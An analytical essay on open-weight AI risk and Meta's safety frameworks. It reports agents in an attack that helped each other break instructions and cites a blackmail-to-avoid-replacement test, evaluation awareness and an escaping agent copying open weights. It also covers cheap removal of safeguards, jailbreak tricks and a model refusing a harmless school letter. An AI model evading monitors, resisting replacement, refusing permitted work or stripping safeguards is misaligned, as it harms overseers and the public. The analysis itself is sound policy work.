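For some biological models, the material is already public. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the properties of proteins, and left viral proteins out of the training data. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. Leaving out viral proteins made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting the properties of those proteins, but barely affected most predictions about other proteins.

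Retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose steeply with model size, as the largest model needed at least three times as much computation as one with 650 million parameters. The biggest open language models have hundreds of times more parameters, so their filters might be much more expensive to undo, but the experiment cannot show by how much. It also measured skill at prediction, and making a weapon takes more than that.

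Filtering is therefore worth doing, and it probably stops casual misuse, but a competent group with a modest budget could get around it. Filtering is less suited to other dangers. A developer can leave out virology and still have a product most people want, but the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write it. O'Brien and colleagues also think that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests. If so, it does little about loss of control, which depends on a system's tendencies.

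### The marginal risk of one release

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that an open release should be judged by its marginal risk compared with closed models and older technologies. They reviewed the research on misuse and found too little evidence to say how large the marginal risk was.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, summarizes a proposed six-step method for estimating the risk that releasing an open model adds. An analyst specifies the threat, then estimates the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then gathers evidence on what the release adds, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

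Suppose a company wants to publish a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software, and criminals could use it to break into hospital networks and demand ransom. In this invented example, criminals already succeed 100 times a year without an open model of this quality. Publishing the model would allow 30 more successful attacks a year, but hospitals could also use it to repair their systems and prevent 10, so the total would rise to 120.

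If somebody else has already published an equally good model, the total is 120 attacks before the company does anything. The company's model might be slightly cheaper to run and so add two more.

| Situation before the release | Attacks a year before | Attacks a year after | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equal open model is already available | 120 | 122 | 2 |
| No equal open model is available | 100 | 120 | 20 |

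The same model is ten times as dangerous in one situation as in the other, and its benefits change in the same way. Where an equal open model is already available, hospitals have had the chance to use it to defend themselves, so the new one prevents few further attacks. A company that defends a release by saying it adds almost no danger should usually admit that the release also adds little security or freedom.

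If another developer would publish an equal model six months later, the first release adds about 10 attacks in the meantime, plus whatever small difference remains afterwards. Holding it back could give hospitals that need to update old software six more months to do so.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between the best open and closed models helps show how much time defenders get. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI tested models' ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It found that the Chinese open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

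The research organisation Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its index of general ability. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber abilities at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. That figure may differ from AISI's more because the tests were different than because of any change since the summer.

AISI warned that the shorter gap between closed and open models leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder. A developer that released an open model as capable as the best closed one would remove that gap.

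### Defenders' use of open models

Zuckerberg's best example of the benefits of openness is the response to the attack on Hugging Face. The company's engineers needed an AI model to help them fight off OpenAI's agents, but the leading closed models' restrictions on cybersecurity work, meant to stop attackers, got in their way. They used a Chinese open model instead, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*.

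A developer could also avoid this problem by giving vetted users a less restricted version of a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar scheme, in which a filtered model consults a database of sensitive knowledge only when working for trusted users. Open weights have an advantage over such schemes, which would have to approve people before an emergency and would probably favour large organisations over the small ones that Zuckerberg wants to help.

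Zuckerberg expects defenders to win in the long run, because AI will eventually make it possible to prove that most of the world's software is secure. That seems plausible for software, since a repair can reach millions of machines within days. But hospitals and water companies often take much longer to install repairs, and an attacker needs only one serious hole that a defender hasn't fixed.

Defenders have fewer advantages in biology. Nobody can update the human immune system overnight, and a vaccine must be tested, manufactured and distributed even if AI designs it in an hour. Zuckerberg partly accepts this difference. He proposes tighter control of dangerous physical materials and faster approval of treatments, rather than relying on wide access to protect people. He also notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so.

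That record is encouraging, but it comes from a period when few people had the necessary skills. If a model gave those skills to many more people, the past rate of attacks would be a poor guide to future attacks. Controls on materials would help whether or not developers publish their weights, so these controls support Zuckerberg's policy only if they work well enough to make the model's help useless.

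### Chinese open models

Zuckerberg is right that the world would have capable open models even with American restraint. Business Standard reports that Chinese companies lead in open weights and that models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 rival the performance of top American systems. They may come closer on general tasks than on dangerous ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on joint testing by AISI and its American counterpart, found the model significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the most recent closed models.

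If Meta published a model no better than Kimi K3, the marginal risk would therefore probably be small, because anyone who wanted such a model could already have one. But Zuckerberg wants American open models to be the best in the world. If Meta published the best open model, criminals would have no equal open model to use instead, and the release would resemble the second row of the table. Zuckerberg could then no longer defend the release by pointing to Chinese models that are just as good.

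His position on China is also hard to reconcile with open release. He supports export controls on chips to slow foreign developers, and he says that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". But when Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers can download it the same day and build on it. He also defends distillation, or training one model on another's answers, which helps developers who are behind catch up. In the 2024 essay he argued that secrecy would achieve little because China's spies could steal the weights anyway. That may be true of a badly protected company, but theft takes effort and can fail, and it does not make the weights available to every criminal as open release does.

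His argument about influence is stronger. Many businesses will choose an open model because it is cheap and they can adapt it, and if the only good ones are Chinese, Chinese developers will decide which questions those models won't answer. An American model would give businesses an alternative. It would not have to be the most capable open model, so Meta could offer it without releasing a model with its most dangerous abilities.

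Chinese competition also limits what American rules on open weights could achieve alone. If such a rule delayed American models by a year and Chinese ones caught up in six months, the effective delay would be at most about six months. An agreement that included China could make the delay longer, though each side would need a way to check whether the other was complying.

### Whether balance of power would restrain a machine

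Zuckerberg applies the same theory to the possibility of AI itself taking control. In the August essay, he says it would be most dangerous for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, because no other system could then check them. He wants many agents, each serving a different person or business, to compete as people do in an economy. He also wants several leading laboratories whose models have different values.

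His worry about secret models is partly justified. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included an internal OpenAI model, and outsiders learned what it could do only after the attack. But a company could let independent evaluators examine its internal models without giving the weights to everyone.

Platformer, a technology newsletter, objects that Zuckerberg worries about somebody monopolizing these systems when the more pressing danger is that nobody will control them. The criticism is a little unfair, because he does discuss loss of control, but he treats it as another case of monopoly, with a machine as the monopolist. His remedy therefore works only if the other machines continue to act in people's interests.

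He thinks they will, because of how he defines alignment. He believes most developers use alignment to impose their own values. He complains that one leading model refused to help with a letter to parents at a school on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. Meta's agents would instead share their users' goals, within legal and safety limits. He writes that if billions of people adopt and scrutinize such agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests".

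Wide adoption would show that people trust the agents, but Weil's worry that systems may behave well only until they can escape applies to these agents too. Even an agent that does share its user's goals is dangerous if the user wants to hurt people, and the user of an open model can remove its safety limits.

For agents to check one another, their flaws also have to be independent. Suppose ten agents each have a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would make them turn against people. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all ten agents have one is one in ten billion. If all ten run on the same weights, it is 10%. The laboratories with different values that Zuckerberg wants would help here, but the distillation he supports might not, because a model that learns from another's answers could pick up some of its faults. Lane's objection to everyone using Meta's models therefore applies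 to loss of control as well as to commercial power.

In the July attack, hundreds of agents helped one another break their instructions, which is evidence against the idea that agents will restrain each other. But all the agents came from one company, so the attack is weaker evidence about how rival companies' agents would treat each other. Agents with different goals might well compete. They might also find it useful to cooperate against the people who could switch them off, and Zuckerberg does not explain what would prevent that.

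He is more candid about self-improving AI and the hundredfold gain in efficiency it might bring. He answers that people should direct the significant majority of the world's AI. Suppose they direct 90% of the computing power and a self-improving system uses the other 10%. If only that system has the hundredfold gain, it would have 1,000 units of intelligence to everyone else's 90, or about eleven times as much. It would need just under 1% of the computing power to match everyone else combined.

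A majority of the machines is therefore no protection unless everyone else gets the improvement quickly. Publishing the new methods and weights might achieve this, and that possibility is probably the best argument for openness in the debate about loss of control. But publication would also give a self-improving system to anyone with enough hardware, including people who would run it without limits. Zuckerberg says AI companies copy each other's innovations within months, which may be too slow if the system is improving every day.

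He also considers the possibility that several laboratories will reach self-improvement at about the same time and that their systems will check each other, though he doubts people can count on those systems being benevolent. He writes that an AI that improves itself is "by definition" pursuing its own goals, but that this is not inherently harmful as long as people keep the balance of power. He says the laboratories should "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if there is any sign of harmful behaviour. A month later he rejected Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown. The two positions are compatible if he thinks no such sign has appeared yet, but he has not said what would count as one.

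Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, doubts that anyone could control such a system. Chan and Ortutay report that he pointed to recent cases in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies. He asked why Meta or anyone else expected to control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He argues in the subtitle of his essay *Control Inversion*, on the website Keep the Future Human, that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it".

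The hacking incidents show that developers sometimes fail to control their current models, but they do not prove that controlling a superintelligence is impossible, and better methods may come. Aguirre's question is still a good one to put to Zuckerberg, because a person whose only protection from one superintelligence is another has to trust a system they cannot understand or overrule, and they may not notice if it stops serving them.

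Aguirre's objection applies equally to a superintelligence that a single careful company keeps on its own servers. Zuckerberg's reply to people who would entrust superintelligence to a small group of experts is that absolute power has rarely turned out to be benevolent. This does not answer Aguirre, who does not want concentrated control either. He wants governments to pause advanced development and steer companies towards tools that people can control.

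Open weights would also make it harder to stop an AI agent that escapes its owner's control. An agent trying to escape from a closed system would have to steal its own weights, which are very large files that the developer can guard, whereas an agent built on an open model could download them to another machine. Even if its owner noticed and switched off the original, nobody could delete every copy of the weights that it might use to start again.

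## What Meta's safety framework requires

In its safety framework, Meta treats as real some dangers that LeCun called far-fetched, but it leaves much to its own judgement.

Meta published the first version of its safety framework, the *Frontier AI Framework*, on 3 February 2025, shortly before the French summit by which the Seoul signatories had promised to produce such frameworks. A much longer version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, followed on 7 April 2026. AGORA's archived copy of the first framework, Meta (2025), is labelled "Version 1.1" but has the same date as the original. The change log in the 2026 document lists only one earlier version, so the changes in 1.1 were probably minor.

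By October 2026 Meta was using a third name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The name appears in Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), which announces two new models but does not explain whether Meta had changed the rules or only the title. The basic method seems unchanged. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) describes Meta assessing the same three kinds of risk as in April, before and after safeguards, against the same levels.

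### What changed in April 2026

Both the 2025 and 2026 versions use threat scenarios, which are sequences of events that could lead to a catastrophe. In one scenario, a small group with little training learns enough biology or chemistry to produce a known weapon. Meta gives each model one of three risk levels, depending on how much the model would help bring about such a scenario.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 | Effect |
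|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control | Tighter |
| Models covered | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models | Those likely to be more capable than Meta's earlier models in a dangerous area, and those trained with at least 10^26 operations | Tighter |
| Test for high risk | "Significant uplift" towards a threat scenario | Deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario | Similar |
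| Test for critical risk | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and safeguards cannot prevent it | The same, or further development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario | Tighter |
| Response to high risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Looser |
| Response to critical risk | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" | Looser |
| Access to a high-risk model | A core research team only | "Heightened access controls" | Vaguer |
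| Who approves release | An unnamed leadership team | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Clearer |
| Public account | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report for each frontier release | Tighter |

The old test for critical risk was very hard to meet. In 2025 Meta defined a model as uniquely enabling a scenario only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this excluded any model if another model, or a few human experts, could do the same job. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, raised this possibility at the time.

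Under the 2026 rules, a model contributes substantially if it is "a material factor" in the outcome. A model that taught novices a dangerous laboratory technique in two months instead of two years would clearly be a material factor, even if it did not uniquely enable anything because a patient expert could have taught them just as fast.

In its change log, Meta presents "substantially contribute" as the new main test for both high and critical risk. This overstates the change for high risk, because "significant uplift" was already a similar test.

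The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model had to show every ability a scenario required before it met the threshold, so a model that helped with only one crucial step might not meet it. The 2026 rules on hacking partly fix this, since automating any single step that currently holds attackers back can count as evidence of high risk. They also consider attacks on networks with security typical of their kind, whereas the old rules considered only networks with the best available protection. This change makes the threshold easier to reach and better reflects the security of most hospitals.

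Meta also made a less visible change to how it assesses marginal risk. In 2025 it counted an outcome as catastrophic only if nobody could bring it about with "existing tools and resources". Rival AI models are existing tools, so a dangerous model could pass as harmless if others were equally dangerous. In 2026 Meta added that the comparison should assume no access to general-purpose AI, so a model can no longer pass because its rivals are equally dangerous.

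However, Meta did not make this change throughout the document, which still defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Suppose 10% of novices complete a dangerous task using only the internet, 30% using the internet and a rival's existing model, and 35% using the internet and Meta's model. Meta's model adds 25 percentage points compared with no AI, but an uplift study as Meta defines it would show only 5.

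The two responses that Meta loosened were less strict than they sounded. Under "do not release", Meta was also supposed to reduce the risk to moderate, the level at which release was allowed. It was unclear whether Meta could release a high-risk model that had good safeguards. Since April 2026 it can, and it has used this rule to release Muse Spark 1.1. According to the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta could not rule out high risk in two areas before safeguards, but judged the risk remaining after them to be moderate or lower.

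"Stop development" meant a pause, which Meta could end in two ways, by finding adequate safeguards or by finding other barriers to the catastrophe. For example, if a model could help someone make a weapon but not deliver it, Meta could add delivery to its list of scenarios and lower the model's rating to high. The 2026 version drops the second option, which is an improvement.

"Develop with Mitigations" is also stricter than it sounds, because Meta would have to pause development of a critical model that lacks adequate safeguards. Meta writes that the limits on access needed for such a model are "functionally incompatible with continued active development", since too many people have to work with a model to develop it. It promises to resume only when tested safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

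More models now count as dangerous, but a dangerous rating no longer means that Meta withholds the model. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced the new version, called it "more rigorous" and did not mention that Meta had removed "Do not release".

### From plan to release

Suppose Meta wants to put a new model into its apps. Under the April 2026 rules, the decision has six stages:

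1. Anticipate. Staff write down what they expect the model to be able to do, how much computing power it will need and how they plan to release it. They choose comparable models, from Meta and elsewhere, to measure it against. They also hold workshops with experts to think of new ways in which it could contribute to a catastrophe.
2. Test without safeguards. Evaluators usually work with a version that has no safety measures, and may train it not to refuse anything, because they want to know the most it could do.
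3. Assign a risk level. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk rate the model as moderate or lower, high, or critical.
4. Apply safeguards. These might include training the model to refuse certain requests, filters on its answers, and monitoring for abuse.
5. Assess the residual risk. Staff attack the safeguards as a determined user would, and judge how much the protected model could still contribute to each scenario.
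6. Decide. The Chief AI Officer or the Director can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release.

Testing a model before adding safeguards can reveal dangerous abilities that a good filter would hide, but that someone could use by stealing the model or defeating its protections. The fifth stage is the weak point because Meta can reclassify a high-risk model as releasable based on its own assessment of its filters.

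Meta keeps certain evaluations away from the teams that train the model, so that those teams cannot train it to pass them. It also tells evaluators to consider whether a model recognizes a test and changes its answers. This evaluation awareness could make the other results too reassuring.

Meta must then publish a preparedness report covering the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for release. It can remove trade secrets, but it promises to explain any cuts as far as it safely can. Meta has to publish the report "in a timely manner", which allows it to do so after people have started using the model. It must update the report if the model is later involved in a major incident or if Meta decides to release the model's weights.

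### Who decides

As Chief AI Officer, Wang, who warned in November that superintelligence was arriving, helps decide how dangerous Meta's models are. The 2026 rules are slightly inconsistent about his power over releases. One passage lets either Wang or the Director approve a model, while another requires Wang's approval. Neither passage gives the Director a veto over him.

Wang also supervises the Director and has to provide enough staff, money and computing power for safety work. He runs the laboratory that builds the models, so he has reasons to want them released on time. A Director who thinks a model needs another two months of testing has to persuade Wang, whose own schedule would slip.

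Employees who think Meta has broken its rules can report this anonymously, and Meta promises not to punish them. Their reports go to the company's internal governance staff and also to Wang and the Director, who may be the people accused.

The April version gives the board of directors only general oversight of whether Meta's products comply with rules. In August, Zuckerberg went further and promised that independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases. That promise may already have had some effect, because Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta judged its open-weight model Muse Spark Open against release criteria derived from the newly named framework. Even if the directors approved those criteria, both they and Wang answer to Zuckerberg.

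### What the numbers mean

The 2025 framework had no fixed figures for sorting models, because Meta thought the science of testing was too immature to support them. The 2026 version has several, though Meta describes most of them as examples it may revise.

Meta counts a model as "frontier", and so covered by the rules, if its training used at least 10^26 calculations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. A model trained with fewer calculations is also covered if it is likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in one of the dangerous areas. This closes a gap that the 2025 rules shared with the Seoul commitments.

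For hacking, evaluators begin with simple challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine. The threshold is a 75% success rate within ten tries. If the tries are independent, a model can reach this threshold with only about a 13% chance of solving a challenge on each try, since 1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 ≈ 0.75.

Meta rates a model as moderate risk or lower if it scores below 75% in every category of simple challenge, and does not have to test it further. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and will not release it until evaluators have tested it on harder challenges, such as breaking into a network of several defended machines or finding and exploiting serious flaws in large, real programs. The 75% threshold therefore does not mark an acceptable amount of danger.

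The figures for biology do set a minimum for release. As an example of what it would accept, Meta says a model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in BioTIER, a set of requests for information that could help somebody develop biological weapons. The minimum falls to 40% when testers use typical methods of getting round the model's safeguards, so a model could meet it while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the requests.

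How worrying this is depends on how many answers an attacker needs and how often they can try. Suppose they need ten particular answers and each attempt succeeds or fails independently:

| Refusal rate | Tries per question | Chance of getting all ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 40% | 1 | 0.6% |
| 40% | 3 | 52% |

A real model may refuse one kind of question every time, so its refusals are not independent. The attacker would also still have to do the laboratory work. But the example shows that a 40% refusal rate protects people mainly when somebody notices repeated attempts and closes the account. That rate is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the document, where Meta promises "consistent refusal" against the best known attacks and says that a model rated moderate or lower "could not" substantially contribute to a threat scenario. Meta can ask for a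 higher rate from more capable models, and it also considers other evidence.

Meta also sets acceptable scores for two tests of a model's tendencies. MASK tests whether a model will contradict what it appears to believe when pressured to lie, and Meta would accept a score of 40% or more. Agentic Misalignment places a model in invented workplaces where a harmful act, such as blackmailing a manager, would help it reach a goal or avoid replacement. Meta would accept a score of up to 50%. If these scores are the shares of honest answers and harmful actions, respectively, Meta could accept a model that is dishonest in most of the MASK tests and acts harmfully in half of the workplaces.

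Both tests put the model in situations that should bring out its worst behaviour, so a score of 50% does not mean that it would blackmail half of its users. Even so, it seems unwise to trust a model with that score with access to one's email. Meta applies the two limits only to fairly capable models, such as those that can complete most programming tasks that take a professional two hours or more.

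### Loss of control

The 2025 framework covered only misuse by people. The Center for AI Policy called this strange, given that experts expected AI agents to be a major trend that year. Meta deliberately left out other risks, writing that it wanted to avoid spreading its efforts across "theoretical risks from particular capabilities that may not plausibly be presented" by the technology it was building. The wording is close to the view of LeCun, then still Meta's chief AI scientist, that the danger depended on machines nobody knew how to build. The framework mentioned deception only as something that could make tests unreliable.

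Fourteen months later, Meta added loss of control as a third area of catastrophic risk. This area covers the loss of two abilities that people rely on to stay in charge: judging whether a model is safe before they deploy it, and monitoring what it does afterwards. AI research could speed up so much that safety testing could not keep pace, or models might behave well in tests and differently in use. A model could also learn to avoid or disable the systems that monitor it.

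Meta assumes that if people lost control of an AI system, serious harm would eventually follow, because the system is unlikely to keep doing what its developers intended indefinitely. It does not try to predict how the harm would happen. This is more pessimistic than Zuckerberg's hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Meta also thinks that loss of control is about as likely with a model used only inside the company as with a released one, so keeping a model closed would not prevent it.

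The tests have two stages here as well. If a model can reliably do two-hour programming tasks without help, or can adapt its behaviour during tests, evaluators move on to more realistic trials. One tests whether the model can do research typical of a senior engineer who improves AI at Meta. A model that could substantially contribute to a scenario is at least high-risk, and further analysis determines whether it is critical. If Wang is right that models will soon automate all AI research, he may have to make this decision about one of Meta's own models before long.

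Meta would also look for signs that overall AI progress was accelerating sharply. It suggests checking whether, at least twice in 18 months, a model gets near-perfect scores on new benchmarks in several fields within six months of their publication. This evidence would arrive late because the acceleration would have to last long enough for this to happen twice.

Meta's main rules do not yet cover the danger that many people think of first, an AI system escaping from its developer's computers and acquiring money or computing power to pursue its goals. Meta lists these as problems that need more research and has not set risk thresholds for them. But it describes acquiring resources as "an instrumental means" to a system's objectives, which is the idea of instrumental convergence that LeCun had spent years playing down.

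### Stricter tests for open release

Meta applies the same three risk levels to open and closed models, but it has to assume a stronger attacker when it plans to publish the weights. For a closed model, evaluators consider an attacker who can enter any prompt, including the best known techniques for bypassing its safeguards. If the model will be open, or customers can fine-tune it, they also consider an attacker who trains it further.

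This changes the tests both before and after safeguards are added. Before, evaluators train the model on material from the dangerous area to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. Afterwards, they must assess whether the safeguards would survive similar training. Meta can count the filters and usage limits on its own servers as safeguards only for a closed release.

The extra tests are reasonable because removing safeguards is common and cheap. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that thousands of altered models without safeguards are available on Hugging Face. OpenAI ran a similar test in 2025 by training its open model gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks. It released gpt-oss after concluding that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. Özcan and colleagues object to this comparison because each release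 raises the level of danger against which developers judge the next one.

Meta does not set a minimum for how hard its evaluators must try. O'Brien and colleagues' retraining experiments showed that an evaluator who stops early may wrongly count a safeguard as durable.

If Meta applies the rule strictly, it should be very difficult to publish the weights of a model that is high-risk before safeguards. Meta would have to show that the model's risk stayed moderate or lower even after an attacker had retrained it, and researchers have not yet found a safeguard that reliably survives retraining. It would be easier to keep the model closed or to publish one that never had the dangerous ability.

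### "Commercially practicable" and "acceptable levels"

Meta promises to protect a critical model's weights from theft and tampering "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". "Technically feasible" is fair, since no company can guarantee that a hostile government's spies will fail. But "commercially practicable" allows Meta to reject a protection because it costs too much or delays a product, and the company does not say how much cost or delay would justify doing so.

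Both versions of the framework attach this condition to the promise to protect critical models but not high-risk ones, so the promise is weaker for the more dangerous models. This may be careless drafting, but it matters because a critical model might cause a catastrophe even if Meta never released it, for example if someone stole the weights. If the best available protection cost $5 billion, about 3% of what Meta may invest in 2026, reasonable people could disagree about whether it was practicable.

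"Acceptable levels" has a similar problem. In its table of risk levels, Meta allows work on a critical model to continue only if "catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels". It does not define "acceptable" there, although another passage requires the risk to be moderate or lower. If the two mean the same thing, Meta could have required moderate or lower risk in the table too. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* also uses the looser term, describing that model's residual risk as acceptable.

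Both versions also say Meta should consider a model's benefits when it decides how to develop and release it. This is sensible in principle, because a rule that ignored benefits would forbid almost everything. But it means Meta could accept greater risks when it expects greater benefits, and Zuckerberg expects enormous benefits from superintelligence. He also thinks a month's delay could itself be dangerous.

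### What California's law adds

In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy correctly complained that nothing in the United States required Meta to keep its own safety promises. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to keep theirs. Meta's revenue is about 400 times the law's revenue threshold, so the law covers it once it trains a large enough model.

Several of the changes Meta made three months later match the law. Meta adopted the law's figure of 10^26 operations and promised to publish a justification whenever it changed the framework. It also chose to compare models with a world without general-purpose AI, which resembles how the law defines catastrophic risk. Meta may have wanted to make these changes anyway, but the overlap suggests the law led to some of the tightening.

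SB 53 requires Meta to follow its current safety rules, but it does not set Meta's thresholds or let officials block a release. Meta can relax a rule as long as it publishes and justifies the change. If it decided that a 60% refusal rate on BioTIER was enough, it would have to publish and explain that decision, but would not need anyone's permission.

How easily a breach of the framework can be shown depends on how precise the rules are. If Meta rated a model high-risk and released it without safeguards, it would plainly have broken its framework. A model that refused only 70% of the BioTIER requests would be a harder case, because Meta calls the 80% figure illustrative. Proving that a protection against theft was "commercially practicable" would be harder still.

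Only the state's attorney general can sue over a violation, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Meta made that much in operating profit roughly every six minutes in 2025. The fine is unlikely to change a decision about a major release, but a public finding that Meta had broken its own safety rules might hurt the company more, especially if people who were harmed could use it in a lawsuit.

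The requirement to justify changes may be more useful. In its April change log, Meta listed its changes but gave no reason for replacing "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". A defensible reason would be that good safeguards can make a dangerous model safe enough to offer through a closed service. If Meta had written this down, outsiders could have asked whether it also applies to a model whose weights anyone can download.

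## Meta's release decisions compared with its framework

Meta released Llama models for two years before it had a safety framework, so those early decisions can't be compared with written rules. The Muse models are a better test because Meta has published, for most of them, the risk levels before and after safeguards and the test results behind both.

| Model | Date | Open or closed | Framework in force | Report | Risk before safeguards | Risk after safeguards |
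|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Open | None | Research paper | No levels existed | No levels existed |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Open | None, though Meta had signed the Seoul commitments | Research paper | No levels existed | No levels existed |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 2025 | Open | Frontier AI Framework | Model card | No level given | No level given |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Previewed April 2025 | Never released | Frontier AI Framework | None | None | None |
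| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Closed | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 28 April 2026 | High for chemical and biological weapons; moderate or lower for hacking and loss of control | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | June 2026 | Closed | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 3 June 2026 | Same as Muse Spark | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | Closed, with access for outside developers | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 9 July 2026 | High for chemical and biological weapons; high not ruled out for hacking; moderate or lower for loss of control | Moderate or lower |
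| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Open | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Model card | Probably outside the framework | Probably outside the framework |

### The Llama models

Meta trained Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests, and Lermen and colleagues undid that training for under $200. Meta tested its next big release, Llama 3.1, more thoroughly. Before publishing it in July 2024, the company checked whether the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, would help people plan a chemical or biological attack.

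Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a study in which pairs of participants spent six hours planning a fictitious attack, some with only the internet and others with Llama as well. Experts graded the plans and found no significant difference between the groups, so Meta judged that releasing the model added little risk. The test was sensible, but it measured only planning, and someone with a good plan may still be unable to grow a virus.

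Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, two months after its first framework. The model card described tests for weapons and cyberattacks but did not rate the models on the framework's scale. The models were probably not very dangerous. Llama 4 Maverick scored 26.1% on a test of practical problems in virology experiments, about half of Muse Spark's 49.7%, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026).

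Meta also previewed Behemoth, a Llama 4 model with about two trillion parameters, but never released it. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed it because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. The reported reason was unrelated to safety, so a later delay is not enough to show caution, even when Meta's executives cite it as evidence.

### Muse Spark before safeguards

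Meta's second framework is dated 7 April 2026, and the company published it the next day, when it launched Muse Spark inside its Meta AI assistant. Meta had concluded that Spark, without safeguards, was probably a high-risk model for chemical and biological weapons. The 2025 framework's prescribed response to that rating was "Do not release", and only the new version clearly allowed a release with safeguards.

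Meta presented its evaluation report in a post on launch day, but the full report is dated 28 April. People had therefore been using the model for 20 days before outsiders could check that version. This is consistent with the framework, in which Meta promises its reports only "in a timely manner".

Evaluators used a version of Spark without safety training to see how much the model could help an attacker. Some tasks were ordinary laboratory problems. Others copied the obstacles that attackers face when they try to acquire, make or release a weapon, and Meta graded how much each answer would help someone overcome the obstacle. It compared Spark with three open-weight models that it does not name. The table shows how often Spark and the best of the three gave answers that were at least "possibly enabling".

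| Kind of task | Muse Spark | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

A model that anyone could already download was about as helpful as Spark, so under the 2025 rules Meta might have argued that Spark enabled nothing that existing tools did not. The revised framework made Meta more careful in this case. It requires Meta to compare a model with a world that has no general-purpose AI, and by that standard Meta had to rate Spark high.

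However, Meta did not fully test whether Spark could help a well-funded group develop a biological weapon with new properties, a scenario the framework covers. It thought Spark might pose a similar risk there, but put off the full assessment until a future release required one. It reasoned that the other scenarios were more relevant because people could use Spark only through Meta's own assistant.

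### Muse Spark after safeguards

Meta's safeguards included refusals, systems to deter people who kept trying to misuse the assistant, and monitoring of users' behaviour over time. Meta kept some details secret so that attackers could not exploit them. The refusals are the easiest safeguard to check, because Meta had published examples of the scores it would accept.

| Test | Meta's limit | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
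|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER: dangerous biology requests refused | At least 80% | 98.0% | 97.7% | About 75% | 95.4% | About 60% |
| MASK: honesty under pressure | At least 40% | 89.1% | 95.7% | 90.3% | About 83% | 44.1% |
| Agentic Misalignment: harmful actions | At most 50% | 47.7% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 51.4% |

Muse Spark did very well on BioTIER, scoring 98.0%. That score is for the whole Meta AI product, including its filters, and the model alone might do worse. Testing the whole product is right for a closed release, since the public could use the model only through it.

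Meta also tried five standard tricks for getting round the refusals, such as hiding a request in a poem. The product still refused at least 92.6% of requests with each trick, far above the 40% that Meta requires. These tricks were fixed texts that evaluators applied to every question. A determined attacker would change approach after each failure, and Meta had not yet tested its biology refusals that way.

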